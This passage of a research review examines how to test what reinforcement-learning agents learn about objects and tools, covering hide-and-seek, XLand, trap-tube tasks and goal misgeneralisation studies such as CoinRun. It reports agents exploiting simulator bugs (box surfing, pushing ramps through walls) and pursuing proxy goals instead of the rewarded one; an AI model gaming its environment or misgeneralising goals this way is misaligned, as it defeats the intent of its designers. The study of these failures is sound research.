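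Ramp defence is the most suggestive stage, because the hiders deal with an object that matters only for what their opponents could do with it. The same network controls hiders and seekers, so the weights used to lock a ramp are also used to climb one. The hiders may therefore be using knowledge that ramps lead over walls, or they may have a simpler habit of locking ramps early, which training strengthened because games that began that way went better. In a simpler arena where agents couldn't lock ramps, the hiders pulled the ramp into their own room instead. This looks like a second way to keep the ramp from the seekers, but those agents had trained separately in that arena, so no single agent was shown to switch between methods. A fort with a roof would be a better test, because a hider that knew why ramps were dangerous would then have no reason to lock them.

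### What the agents were given

The agents received each box, ramp and other agent as a separate entry in a list, so they did not have to find objects in an image. Each entry contained a position and velocity, and also a size for boxes of variable shape. The network did not use the entry for anything behind a wall or outside the agent's 135-degree field of view. The agents also had 30 range sensors, which measured distances to their surroundings.

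The network then passed each entry through an encoder, a layer that turns it into a standard-length list of numbers. It used one encoder for all boxes and another for all ramps. An attention mechanism, which lets the network weigh the entries against each other, combined the results regardless of their order. A recurrent layer gave the network memory.

The designers had already sorted the objects into kinds, so the agents never had to learn that two boxes are the same kind of thing or that a ramp is a different kind. The experiment therefore can't test the "ladder category" explanation. The agents did have to learn which kinds of object to move, where to put them and when, so the experiment provides evidence about learning uses, but hardly any about discovering categories.

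Agents can play hide-and-seek from images. In *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), the agents processed images with a four-layer convolutional network, so anything they learned about objects had to come from pixels. *AgentGarten* (2026) reused OpenAI's game with agents built on a pretrained foundation model. These agents saw only images, acted by writing short programs, and kept written notes between rounds of five games. The hiders built shelters by round 4, and the seekers crossed walls with a ramp by round 10. One seeker whose jump fell short moved the ramp closer and tried again.

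Comparing fifty games with 100 million is not fair, as the paper points out. The new agents already had abstract knowledge of objects and tools from pretraining, whereas the 2019 agents started from random weights. But seekers of both kinds learned to use ramps despite their very different knowledge, so that milestone alone does not show which kind of agent reached it.

### Box surfing

In the simulator, an agent's movement action applies a force to the agent even when the agent isn't touching the ground. An agent standing on a box can therefore grab the box and move it across the floor. A person standing on a crate can't do this by pulling on the crate.

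Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, class surfing as exploiting a bug in the physics simulator. They list it with two other tricks from the same project. Before the arena had boundaries, hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Quanta Magazine presents surfing more favourably, as a more inventive use of tools than the programmers had imagined.

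Box surfing counts as an affordance in this simulator under Khetarpal and colleagues' definition, because riding a box reliably achieves the intended movement. But the seekers had learned something about simulated boxes that isn't true of real ones. Surfing is therefore good evidence that training found uses the designers had not planned, but not that the agents understood boxes as people do. It appeared about 270 million episodes after ramp defence, which suggests a long search more than a sudden insight.

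### Five tests outside the game

Watching the game couldn't show for certain what the agents had learned, so Baker and colleagues built five new tasks with the same actions and types of objects as the game. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained with a curiosity reward. Before each test, they reset the network's final layer to random values.

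| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go left or right behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then return to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
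| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as training from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The results are averages over three seeds, or six for the blueprint test, and the researchers say the differences were "not drastic". Sequential lock is the only task that involves ramps, but it also requires memory, so we can't attribute the advantage on that task to ramps alone.

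The researchers used object counting to test whether the agent had a sense of object permanence. They froze the policy and trained only a small classifier on its memory state, so this isn't really a fine-tuning test. If each box is equally likely to go either way, always answering "three" is right 20 times in 64, or 31%, so only a score well above that means much. An agent could also succeed by remembering which way each box had been moving, without treating the hidden boxes as still there. Later tests of object permanence use controls from animal research to rule out such explanations.

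Most surprisingly, hiders that had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes learned to build one around a cylinder more slowly than a network trained from scratch.

### Did features carry over without skills?

Baker and colleagues conjecture that the hide-and-seek agents did better on tests where they could reuse features, meaning information a network computes from its input, such as where the nearest box is. They suggest that an advantage on the other tests would have required reusing skills, such as carrying boxes into position, and they think these skills were too entangled with the rest of the game to be separated from it. OpenAI likewise says the agents had a "latent skill" for precise building, but that a small amount of training wasn't enough for them to use it in other contexts.

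The best support comes from running the same tests on policies that the researchers saved at each stage. On the two building tasks, the stage 1 policy, saved before any tool use, did about as well as the later ones, so practice at building forts probably wasn't what helped with the blueprint task. On lock and return, however, the stage 6 policy did 20% better than the stage 1 policy, so later training did improve something useful for navigation or memory.

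The object-counting results fit the conjecture badly. The policy was frozen, so only its features could help, and the hide-and-seek agents should have done well. They did worse than the curiosity-trained agents. The stage 1 policy had far outperformed every baseline, but the agents lost this ability in later training. The researchers suggest that counting depends on something unrelated to skill with objects, which may be right, but even so, only some features carried over.

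The curiosity-trained agents came in several versions, with different bonuses. The versions that had become better at moving objects also did better on three of the five tests, including shelter construction. Some skill, or something that develops alongside it, apparently can carry over to the tests.

Resetting the final layer may also have concealed skills the agents had learned. That layer turns the network's internal state into actions, so an agent that knew how to place a box would have to relearn which actions to take. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) found that splitting an image classifier between layers that had adapted to each other could by itself harm performance when the transferred layers were kept frozen. Baker and colleagues let the transferred layers adapt in four of their tests, which should reduce the harm but may not remove it.

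A more direct check would be to transfer different parts of the network and compare the results. *TD-JEPA* (2025) includes a similar experiment with other agents. Agents that kept only their encoders scored almost nothing at first but still learned efficiently, as one would expect if they reused features but not skills. For hide-and-seek, one could compare agents that keep only their encoders, agents with a reset final layer and agents with everything intact. If all three learned equally fast, the conjecture would look much stronger.

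### How to read a fine-tuning result

Slow learning doesn't prove that a skill was absent, because fine-tuning can destroy a skill before the new task requires it. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot arm a four-part task after training it on the last two parts. With ordinary fine-tuning, the arm did no better than one trained from scratch, because it lost the old skills while learning the first two parts. When the researchers also trained it to keep imitating its earlier behaviour, it completed all four parts 80% of the time. The hide-and-seek agents might have lost their building skills in a similar way, but nobody has shown this.

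Some kinds of earlier learning may not speed up later learning, even if the agent retains them. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) found that pretraining a network's estimates of future reward gave little or no benefit and made learning worse on several tasks.

Faster learning shows that something from the earlier training helped, which can be skill or something much less than knowledge of objects. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), fine-tuning converges exponentially faster as the earlier skills improve. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) first trained networks to predict sequences from a randomly generated process unrelated to their later tasks, which involved moving simulated bodies. This raised their average score on those tasks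 from 67.7 to 73.6, a larger gain than from pretraining on Wikipedia. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image classifiers learned faster partly because their earlier weights had picked up low-level statistics of the data, with no visual or semantic structure.

An agent's habits can also make fine-tuning easier. According to *From Prior to Pro* (2026), a policy is easy to fine-tune when it already tries good actions fairly often. An agent that habitually grabs whatever is nearby would find the reward for locking a box sooner, even if it knew nothing about boxes. Resetting the final layer removes much of this head start, which strengthens the hide-and-seek tests.

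How much of an agent's skill can be credited to hide-and-seek therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs 10 million episodes to learn the blueprint task from scratch, 8 million after curiosity training and 7 million after hide-and-seek. Hide-and-seek saves 3 million episodes compared with starting from scratch, but only 1 million compared with curiosity training. Only that 1 million can be credited to something special to hide-and-seek, such as knowledge of how to place boxes. If a policy saved at stage 1, before the hiders learn to build forts, also needs 7 million, then none of the saving comes from learning to build forts. The saved policies of Baker and colleagues gave roughly that result on both building tasks.

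## Testing agents in situations that training never contained

The hide-and-seek agents had practised with ramps for hundreds of millions of games, so watching them play couldn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar problem. That requires a task they haven't practised. The best-known test of this kind comes from XLand, a family of simulated worlds built by the AI company DeepMind. An agent there used a loose slab as a ramp to climb to a ledge it couldn't otherwise reach, although training had never started it in such a position. It is hard to tell whether the agent understood what it was doing, partly because DeepMind reports the episode as an anecdote.

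### The worlds, the goals and the training

A program builds each XLand world from floor tiles at up to six heights, with ramps between some of them. It adds movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and flat slabs in three colours. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other makes an object or player vanish for three seconds.

Goals are combinations of relations, such as being near a purple pyramid or having a black cube on the orange floor. There are 212 basic relations between players, objects and floors, built from "near", "on", "see" and "hold". In the generated test games, a goal had up to three alternatives, each requiring up to three relations to be true at once. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is true.

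The policy receives the goal, a small colour image from the agent's viewpoint and some information about its movement and anything it is holding. It doesn't receive the reward, so the agent has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, it gets no list of the objects around it. But as *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* explains, training taught the network about objects more directly than reward alone would. An extra output predicted whether each relation in the goal was currently true, and training corrected the predictions using the simulator's records. No goal mentions slabs, so the network didn't get this direct training about them.

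DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes five generations of agents. Each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. A filter kept only tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. The first two generations were, unusually, rewarded for making their goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. This encouraged the agents to keep interfering with objects, which may help to explain the ramp.

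### Showing that a task is new

An evaluator can rarely inspect every situation an agent met in training, but can inspect the rules of the program that generated those situations. In XLand, the program lays the tiles, then takes the largest connected stretch of exposed floor as the playable area and places every object there. A training episode therefore can't start with the target on a ledge that has no route up.

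Removing the test tasks from training doesn't guarantee that the test situations are new to the agents. DeepMind removed its 11,746 automatically generated test tasks from training, and it rejected any training game that matched a test game, including those that matched only after colours were swapped. But those test tasks came from much the same generator as the training tasks. The 42 tasks that the researchers built by hand differ more from the training tasks, though some differ more than others. For example, the agents had never trained on hide-and-seek, one of the 42, but they had trained on games in which one player's goal was to see the other.

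The guarantee about the ledge also covers only how an episode starts. During play, an object could land out of reach, and nothing in the rules stops an agent from leaning a slab against a wall and walking up it. The agents had also practised walking up fixed ramps. So although the problem was new, some of the actions needed to solve it may have been familiar. An evaluator with access to training records could search for slabs that ended up bridging two floors.

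Bugs can also make a program produce situations that its rules exclude. In one generated test task, a rare physics bug put the target outside the reachable area. If the same bug occurred in training, the agents may have occasionally encountered an unreachable object, although the filter should have discarded tasks in which they never scored.

### Solvable tasks and useful scores

The final agents earned at least some reward in 95% of the generated test tasks. The researchers examined the rest and concluded that even a person couldn't solve them. Nearly all required another player to hold something or stand on a particular floor, which the agent could not force. The explanation is believable, but it came after the failures, and an evaluator who looks for flaws in a task only when the agent fails it will make the agent look better than it is. It is safer to have a person or a script solve each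 task before the agent tries.

One of the hand-built tasks also asks the agent to get another player onto a certain floor, but this player follows the agent, so the agent only has to lead the way. The agent never managed this without further training, so its failure could easily make a solvable task look impossible.

An evaluator also needs to know what score an agent would get without the ability being tested. One hand-built task rewards the agent for staying where it starts. Another requires the agent to keep a sphere off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. A fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it fell. A fifth-generation agent often pinned the sphere against a wall with its body. DeepMind's list of hand-built tasks records only whether the agent ever earned any reward, so the two solutions count equally. The Kempner Institute's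 *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* points out that even total reward can be a poor guide to what an agent knows when several strategies earn a good score.

Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test in many worlds. DeepMind did this for some of its tests, but the detailed evidence for the ramp comes from one episode. For hide-and-seek, the researchers saved 13 copies of the agent at different points in the last generation's training and tried all 169 pairings, each in 1,000 worlds. In another test, they changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. Over 500 tasks, the agent did almost as well as when the researchers also wiped its memory at the change, so the old goal barely interfered.

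### How one agent reached the ledge

The agent's goal was to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but no ramp led there. The agent first moved around the raised block, as if looking for a ramp, and then began throwing objects. Around five seconds into the episode, a slab it had thrown landed partly on the upper floor, and the agent froze it there with its gadget. A moment later the pyramid was in view, with the slab leading up to it, and the agent's value estimate, the network's running prediction of future reward, rose sharply. The agent then walked up the slab to the pyramid.

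The agent may have understood that it needed a ramp and set about making one, or it may have scattered objects until a way up appeared. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* leaves both possibilities open, suggesting that the agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects or may just move things around when it doesn't know what to do.

The second account fits the evidence better. The early reward for making goals true and false again would have encouraged this kind of habit, and the agent behaved similarly elsewhere. In a puzzle with three cubes, it had to put the purple cube near both the black and yellow cubes while keeping those two apart. It reshuffled the cubes for most of a minute, happened on an arrangement that worked, and stopped. DeepMind writes that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental", though it reports that they occur consistently.

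Scattering doesn't fully explain what the agent did, though. The agent froze the slab at a useful moment and then used it as a ramp, although it wasn't one of the fixed ramps. This is some evidence that the agent recognised a usable ramp once one existed, even if it hadn't planned to make one.

The rise in the value estimate is weaker evidence. It came after the agent had frozen the slab, when both the pyramid and the route to it were in view. In another episode, the estimate for one of the agent's options jumped when the agent saw a yellow sphere it needed. The rise at the ledge could therefore reflect seeing the pyramid, seeing a way up, or both. Showing the agent the same view without the slab would help separate these explanations.

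Other changes to the test would separate the two accounts of the throwing.

| Change | If the agent knows it needs a ramp | If it scatters objects until a way up appears |
|---|---|---|
| The only slab starts far away, behind many cubes | Fetches the slab | Throws whatever is nearest |
| There are only spheres, which can't form a ramp | Has little reason to throw them | Throws them anyway |
| The slab already leans against the wrong ledge | Moves it to the right one | Leaves it or throws it at random |

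A useful baseline would be a script that throws objects at random, freezes any slab that comes to rest against a ledge, and climbs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the script reaches the pyramid in 30 of 100 new worlds and the agent in 80. The 95% Wilson intervals would be 22% to 40% and 71% to 87%, so the agent would clearly outperform the script. If the agent also succeeded in about 30, we could explain its success without assuming that it plans.

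### The failures and a puzzling table

The agents did badly at some related tasks. In the gap tasks, they had to reach an object across a chasm, but they fell in and couldn't get out. Training had no inescapable places, and the researchers suggest that the agents assume they can't get trapped. The agents may not be assuming anything, though, because an agent that has never lost anything by falling has no reason to avoid edges, even without such an assumption.

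The agents also failed when they had to build several ramps to climb several floors, as one would expect from scattering. If chance produces a usable ramp in 30% of episodes, and a second ramp is equally likely and independent of the first, both will appear in only 9%. But the failure doesn't settle whether the agents understood ramps, because an agent that did might also struggle when each freeze lasts only five seconds.

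Soon after publication, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that DeepMind's videos show agents reaching the high pyramid in several ways, yet the agent never earned any reward on a hand-built climbing task. He asked whether the tool use was real or DeepMind had picked out a few lucky clips.

One possible answer from the discussion was that the list contains a mistake, since a chart in DeepMind's announcement appears to show some reward on a task labelled "Tool use". Another was that the agents could build one ramp but the failed task needed several. XLand goals specify only the relations to bring about, such as being near the pyramid, and never the method. This rules out another suggestion, that the successful agents' goals told them to use objects as tools.

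The list itself has three entries for tool use, and two of them conflict with the text of the same paper.

| Task | Mark in the list | Account in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Climb 1: use objects to reach a higher floor | No reward | An agent builds a ramp and reaches the target |
| Gap 1: reach an object across a gap | Some reward | Agents fall into the chasm and stay there |
| Gap 2: the same with a bigger gap | No reward | The same |

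The idea that the failed task needed several ramps doesn't fit the list well, because the entry for Climb 1 mentions only one higher floor and none of the 42 descriptions mentions several ramps. A low success rate might explain the mark, since the list doesn't give the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. But this wouldn't explain the conflict over the gap. If someone accidentally swapped the marks for Climb 1 and Gap 1, which are next to each other, both conflicts would disappear. This is only a guess, and we can't check it against the chart, which doesn't identify its "Tool use" task.

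The videos are strong evidence that the agents climbed to the pyramid at least once, but they don't show how often the agents succeeded.

### Half an hour of further training

DeepMind also gave the final agent 100 million more steps, about 30 minutes of training, on each of a range of hand-built tasks. It compared the results with the agent's zero-shot scores and with agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps. Of the 900 points theoretically available in an episode, agents trained from scratch scored at least 9%, the zero-shot agent 39% and the fine-tuned agent 77%. The agents were closer to the best possible scores than these percentages suggest, because even a perfect agent usually needs time to reach the objects.

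The researchers also report an average improvement of 340% from fine-tuning, although 77 is only about twice 39. The 340% figure is presumably an average of each task's percentage improvement, which gives heavy weight to tasks with very low starting scores. One clear gain was on the follower task, where the agent learned to lead the other player to the target floor.

The agents trained from scratch failed most of the tasks, but they are too weak a baseline to isolate the effect of knowing about tools. Before fine-tuning began, the final agent had already trained for about 2,000 times as many steps and could move around and pick things up.

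### Whether capable agents must contain a model of their world

Tests like these can only sample the situations an agent might face. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. People use "world model" loosely, including for video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Here it means an estimate of P, the next-state probabilities in Khetarpal and colleagues' affordance formula. A good enough world model would therefore also show roughly what the environment affords for any given intent.

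The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent's policy takes a goal as input and involves no randomness. Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If n is greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

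|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the slippery ladder that works 80% of the time, and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 when n = 11 and 0.06 when n = 101. An agent needs a more accurate model to be competent at longer goals.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose the agent has to try the slippery ladder ten times, returning to the foot after each attempt. It can aim for more than r successful climbs or for at most r, and its actions show which it chose. With r = 7, "more than 7" has a 68% chance, so an optimal agent aims for that. With r = 8, "more than 8" has only a 38% chance, so the agent switches to "at most 8". An observer who sees the switch at 8 can work out that a climb succeeds between about 74% and 84% of the time, without testing the ladder.

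The argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent, if optimal, needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that no useful limits on the probabilities can be inferred from its policy. They also tried their method on agents that broke the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, they still recovered a fairly accurate model of it, and the model's average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

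XLand doesn't meet the original assumptions, because its agents see only their own viewpoint and choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with limited views and randomness, and to less general agents. The XLand results still don't establish that the agents had an accurate model of slabs and ledges. That would require evidence that they were competent at the necessary goals, which is a much stronger result than earning some reward in nearly every task.

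The theorem shows that a world model can be recovered from an agent's policy, whatever produced that policy. It does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous lookup table, like the one in Block's machine, would also contain a world model in this sense if it chose the right action for every goal. Someone who thinks having a concept requires using an internal state would want more evidence.

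The theorem also doesn't guarantee success in a changed environment. It assumes the agent is competent in one environment and derives a model of that environment. If an evaluator saws halfway through the ladder, the probabilities change, and an agent with a perfect model of the intact ladder may climb the damaged one and fall.

Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, because it requires knowing what causes what. For example, a ladder might unfold at the same moment as a lamp comes on. The transition probabilities show that the two happen together, which is enough to plan for any goal in that world, but they don't show whether the lamp triggers the ladder or the ladder triggers the lamp. An agent could therefore achieve every goal as reliably as possible without learning whether the ladder would still unfold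 if someone disconnected the lamp.

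## Changing the look, shape or function of an object

A ladder's colour, shape, position and use usually go together in training, so an evaluator who wants to know what an agent has learned about ladders has to change one of these without changing the others.

An evaluator can change a single property, as in the earlier test with a blue ladder, to see whether it matters at all. The evaluator can also put two properties in conflict to see which matters more. For example, if an agent has trained only with brown ladders, the evaluator can put a blue ladder at one end of a room and a brown bookcase at the other and see where the agent goes. The less important property may still influence the agent somewhat.

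### The trap tube

The trap-tube task is a classic example from animal research. Food lies inside a transparent horizontal tube, next to a hole that leads down into a trap. The animal must use a stick to get the food out without moving the food over the hole. An animal that succeeds reliably may understand that food falls into holes, or it may have learned a rule such as "put the stick in at the end farther from the food".

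To separate the two, researchers turn the tube upside down. The trap is now on top, where it can't catch anything, so an animal that understands traps has no reason to avoid it. In Wenke and colleagues' summary, most chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and New Caledonian crows kept avoiding the harmless trap. But Taylor (2020) gives a more favourable account of the crows. Three of six learned the original task, then solved versions without irrelevant features such as the blue rim around the hole, and then passed the inverted-tube test.

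Apes' results on trap tasks depend on how they have to use the stick. *How great apes perform on a modified trap tube task* describes a tube that let apes either push the food or rake it towards themselves. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee preferred raking, and they avoided the trap only when the trap worked. All three failed the original task, which required pushing. *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool Use Is Removed* (2009) also found that including a tool greatly affected whether chimpanzees solved the problem. An ape may therefore know something about traps and still fail because it can't manage the stick.

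Failing the inverted-tube test is weak evidence against understanding, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. Adult humans also showed an unnecessary preference for the far end of the tube when Silva, Page and Silva gave them trap-tube problems in *Methodological–conceptual problems in the study of chimpanzees’ folk physics*. Passing is better evidence, but inverting the tube changes its appearance as well as its function. An animal with the rule "keep food away from holes in the floor" would pass without knowing that food falls. A better test would block the hole with a clear cover, which changes the function but hardly changes the look, and would put the animal at a disadvantage if it avoided the trap.

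### The trap tube as a grid world

Wenke and colleagues turned the puzzle into a task for reinforcement-learning agents. It takes place on a 12-by-12 grid, where three numbers, serving as a colour, describe the object in each cell. The food sits between two tube walls, with a trap on one side and an exit on the other. The agent can't walk through the walls, trap or exit, but the food can pass through the exit, so the agent has to grasp a tool and use it to clear a path to the food. It has 50 steps to do so.

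The researchers changed the task in three ways, using labels from *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011). The "perceptual" change alters the layout, including the tube's size and the positions of the tool, trap and exit. The "structural" change recolours the ground and everything else except the agent and the food. The "symbolic" change swaps the tool's appearance with that of an object drawn from a list of four.

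These labels are misleading. Most people would call a change of colour perceptual, and an agent doesn't need to understand symbols to push something that looks like a piece of wall. The list of four objects also includes the tool itself, so if the program chooses evenly, a quarter of the "symbolic" tests are the same as the original task. None of the changes alters what an object does, so the study has no test equivalent to inverting the tube.

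The agents with a curiosity reward had solved the original task in all five runs, but they solved none of the altered versions except those identical to the original. A script that replayed the winning moves would have passed the colour tests, because changing only the colours leaves every object in the same place. What the agents had learned therefore depended more on appearance than a memorised route would. This is unsurprising, since they had trained on one unchanging puzzle and were never rewarded for ignoring colour.

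Wenke and colleagues then trained new agents with all three kinds of change at once. The table gives the average success of the new agents that received the curiosity reward.

| What varied in the test | Success |
|---|---|
| Layout ("perceptual") | 2% |
| Colours ("structural") | 0% |
| Tool's appearance ("symbolic") | 40% |
| Layout and colours | 0% |
| Layout and tool's appearance | 30% |
| Colours and tool's appearance | 33% |
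| All three, as in training | 24% |

These scores come from the point in training where the agents did best overall, so they are somewhat inflated. Even so, the agents solved only a quarter of the tasks of the kind they had trained on. They had little skill to transfer, so their failures on the other tests are hard to interpret. Wenke and colleagues expect that the same agents might master these tasks with enough computing power.

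Another difficulty with the colour tests is that the trap and exit always face each other across the tube, so when both have unfamiliar colours, an agent may have to try one and remember what happened. But an agent that handled the tool well and guessed between the two would still choose the exit about half the time, so a score of 0% suggests a more basic problem.

Oddly, the table also shows that the agents never succeeded when the layout and colours changed, but succeeded 24% of the time when the tool's appearance could change too. If a quarter of those harder tasks left the tool looking like a tool, the agents must have solved none of that quarter and about a third of the rest, so they apparently did better when the tool looked like something else. The paper doesn't explain this, and changing the tool's appearance may make some puzzles easier for reasons unrelated to understanding tools.

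Such failures can show both a missing concept and too little variety in training. The agents trained on one puzzle had no concept of a tool that still applied after the tool changed colour, possibly because their training lacked variety. To distinguish a limit of the training method from a lack of variety, researchers have to add variety, check that the agents learn the varied task, and then repeat the test.

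### Tools of different shapes

Varying the tool during training can produce more flexible behaviour. In *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use in a Reaching and Dragging Task*, Nguyen and Choe (2020) trained a simulated arm to drag an out-of-reach object to the bottom of an arena, using a tool shaped like a T, an L or an I. The agent received images and joint readings. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, it was directly encouraged to use tools, with small rewards for reaching the tool, gripping it and touching the object with it.

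In 100 attempts with each tool, the trained agent succeeded 62% of the time with the T, 50% with the L and 45% with the I. With the T, it usually hooked the object and pulled. The I has no hook, and in 71% of its successes with that tool, the agent reached well past the object and made a wide sweep, which kept the object from slipping off. Occasionally the agent swung the tool at the object like a bat or threw the tool at it.

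The L was the most revealing tool because the agent's use of it depended on which way the tip pointed. The agent used the L like a T when the tip faced the object. When the tip faced away, the agent either swept with the shaft or moved the tool around the object to hook it. The text and the table of results give different methods for 60% of these cases, and the detailed percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 20 episodes described. In both versions, the agent mostly used the hook for distant objects and the shaft for nearer ones.

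This is good evidence that the agent's handling depended on the tool's shape and the object's position. But all three shapes appeared in training, so the agent could have learned a separate habit for each. Nguyen and Choe left tests with new tools to future work, although other researchers have run such tests on robots. The obvious test is to train the agent on the T and the I, then give it the L. An agent that recognised the hook as the useful part should turn the tip towards the object without further practice.

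The success rates are a weaker measure of such knowledge, because most failures occurred when the gripper didn't grasp the tool properly. Poor handling can hide whatever the agent knows about the object, as with the apes that could rake but not push.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also keep its abilities in a new situation but pursue a goal other than the one its reward was for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in deep reinforcement learning.

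Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen collection. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The training levels were varied enough to teach the agents to run and jump in unfamiliar places, but going right had always earned the same reward as reaching the coin.

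Counting coins without comparing the result to a baseline would have hidden the problem. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.1% of levels where it could be anywhere, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small advantage may reflect better survival, since an agent that avoids lava passes more places where a coin might be. Langosco and colleagues use a similar baseline by counting how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

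The agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to "go right". To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the agent's value estimate was highest just before the wall, and it was also high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. An agent's actions and its value estimate can therefore depend on different features of the same scene. This is a reason for caution about the XLand ramp episode, where a jump in the value estimate seemed to show what the agent had noticed.

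In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins evenly over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. So this kind of training can produce an agent that goes for the coin, and the original failure came from what the training levels contained. More variety was needed in a maze game where the cheese was originally always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where it could appear, and agents kept relying on the corner until that area was quite large.

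In the experiment closest to tool use, an agent explored a maze of keys and locked chests. Each chest it opened used up one key and earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though they needed only half of them and the detour delayed the reward. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display, which were only pictures of keys it already had.

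These agents could use a key to open a chest, but they did not appear to understand when a key stops being useful. An agent must understand this to fetch tools only when they help. In the training mazes, an agent that counted the chests would have behaved the same as one that sought keys regardless of their use.

### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

It isn't always obvious whether a failing agent is pursuing the wrong goal or just behaving badly. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of the path τ that it takes:

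p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first explanation averages the path's likelihood over the possible rewards R that the agent could be seeking. The second averages it over "devices" d, which are fixed rules for reacting to observations, with no goal. The weights η give the initial probability of each reward or rule. The policy counts as misgeneralising if it earns little reward and, on average, its paths are more likely under the first explanation than under the second.

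The researchers checked this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that went efficiently to the goal's old position, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the goal-seeking explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which made goal-seeking about e^15.9, or 8 million, times as likely. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation was more likely. Larger environments have too many possible rewards and rules for this calculation to be practical, and the researchers judged their trained agents by simpler comparisons like the permeable wall.

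### Colour against shape in 276 pairs

Moving the coin tests whether an agent pursues an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also ran the original version of the test with the yellow gem and the red line, which tests whether an agent pursues a colour or a shape. Their agent, trained on a yellow line, chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where the line blocked the way to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this apparent preference for colour over shape had much to do with which colour channel the agent used. Among 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, how strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

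In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a much larger scale. Their agents move around 8-by-8 mazes, which they see as colour images. During training, the maze contains one rewarded object, which is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step.

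The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then trained a copy of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in all. To test the agents, they added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 episodes, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

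Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between such pairs, so Brown and Young first checked whether they did. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

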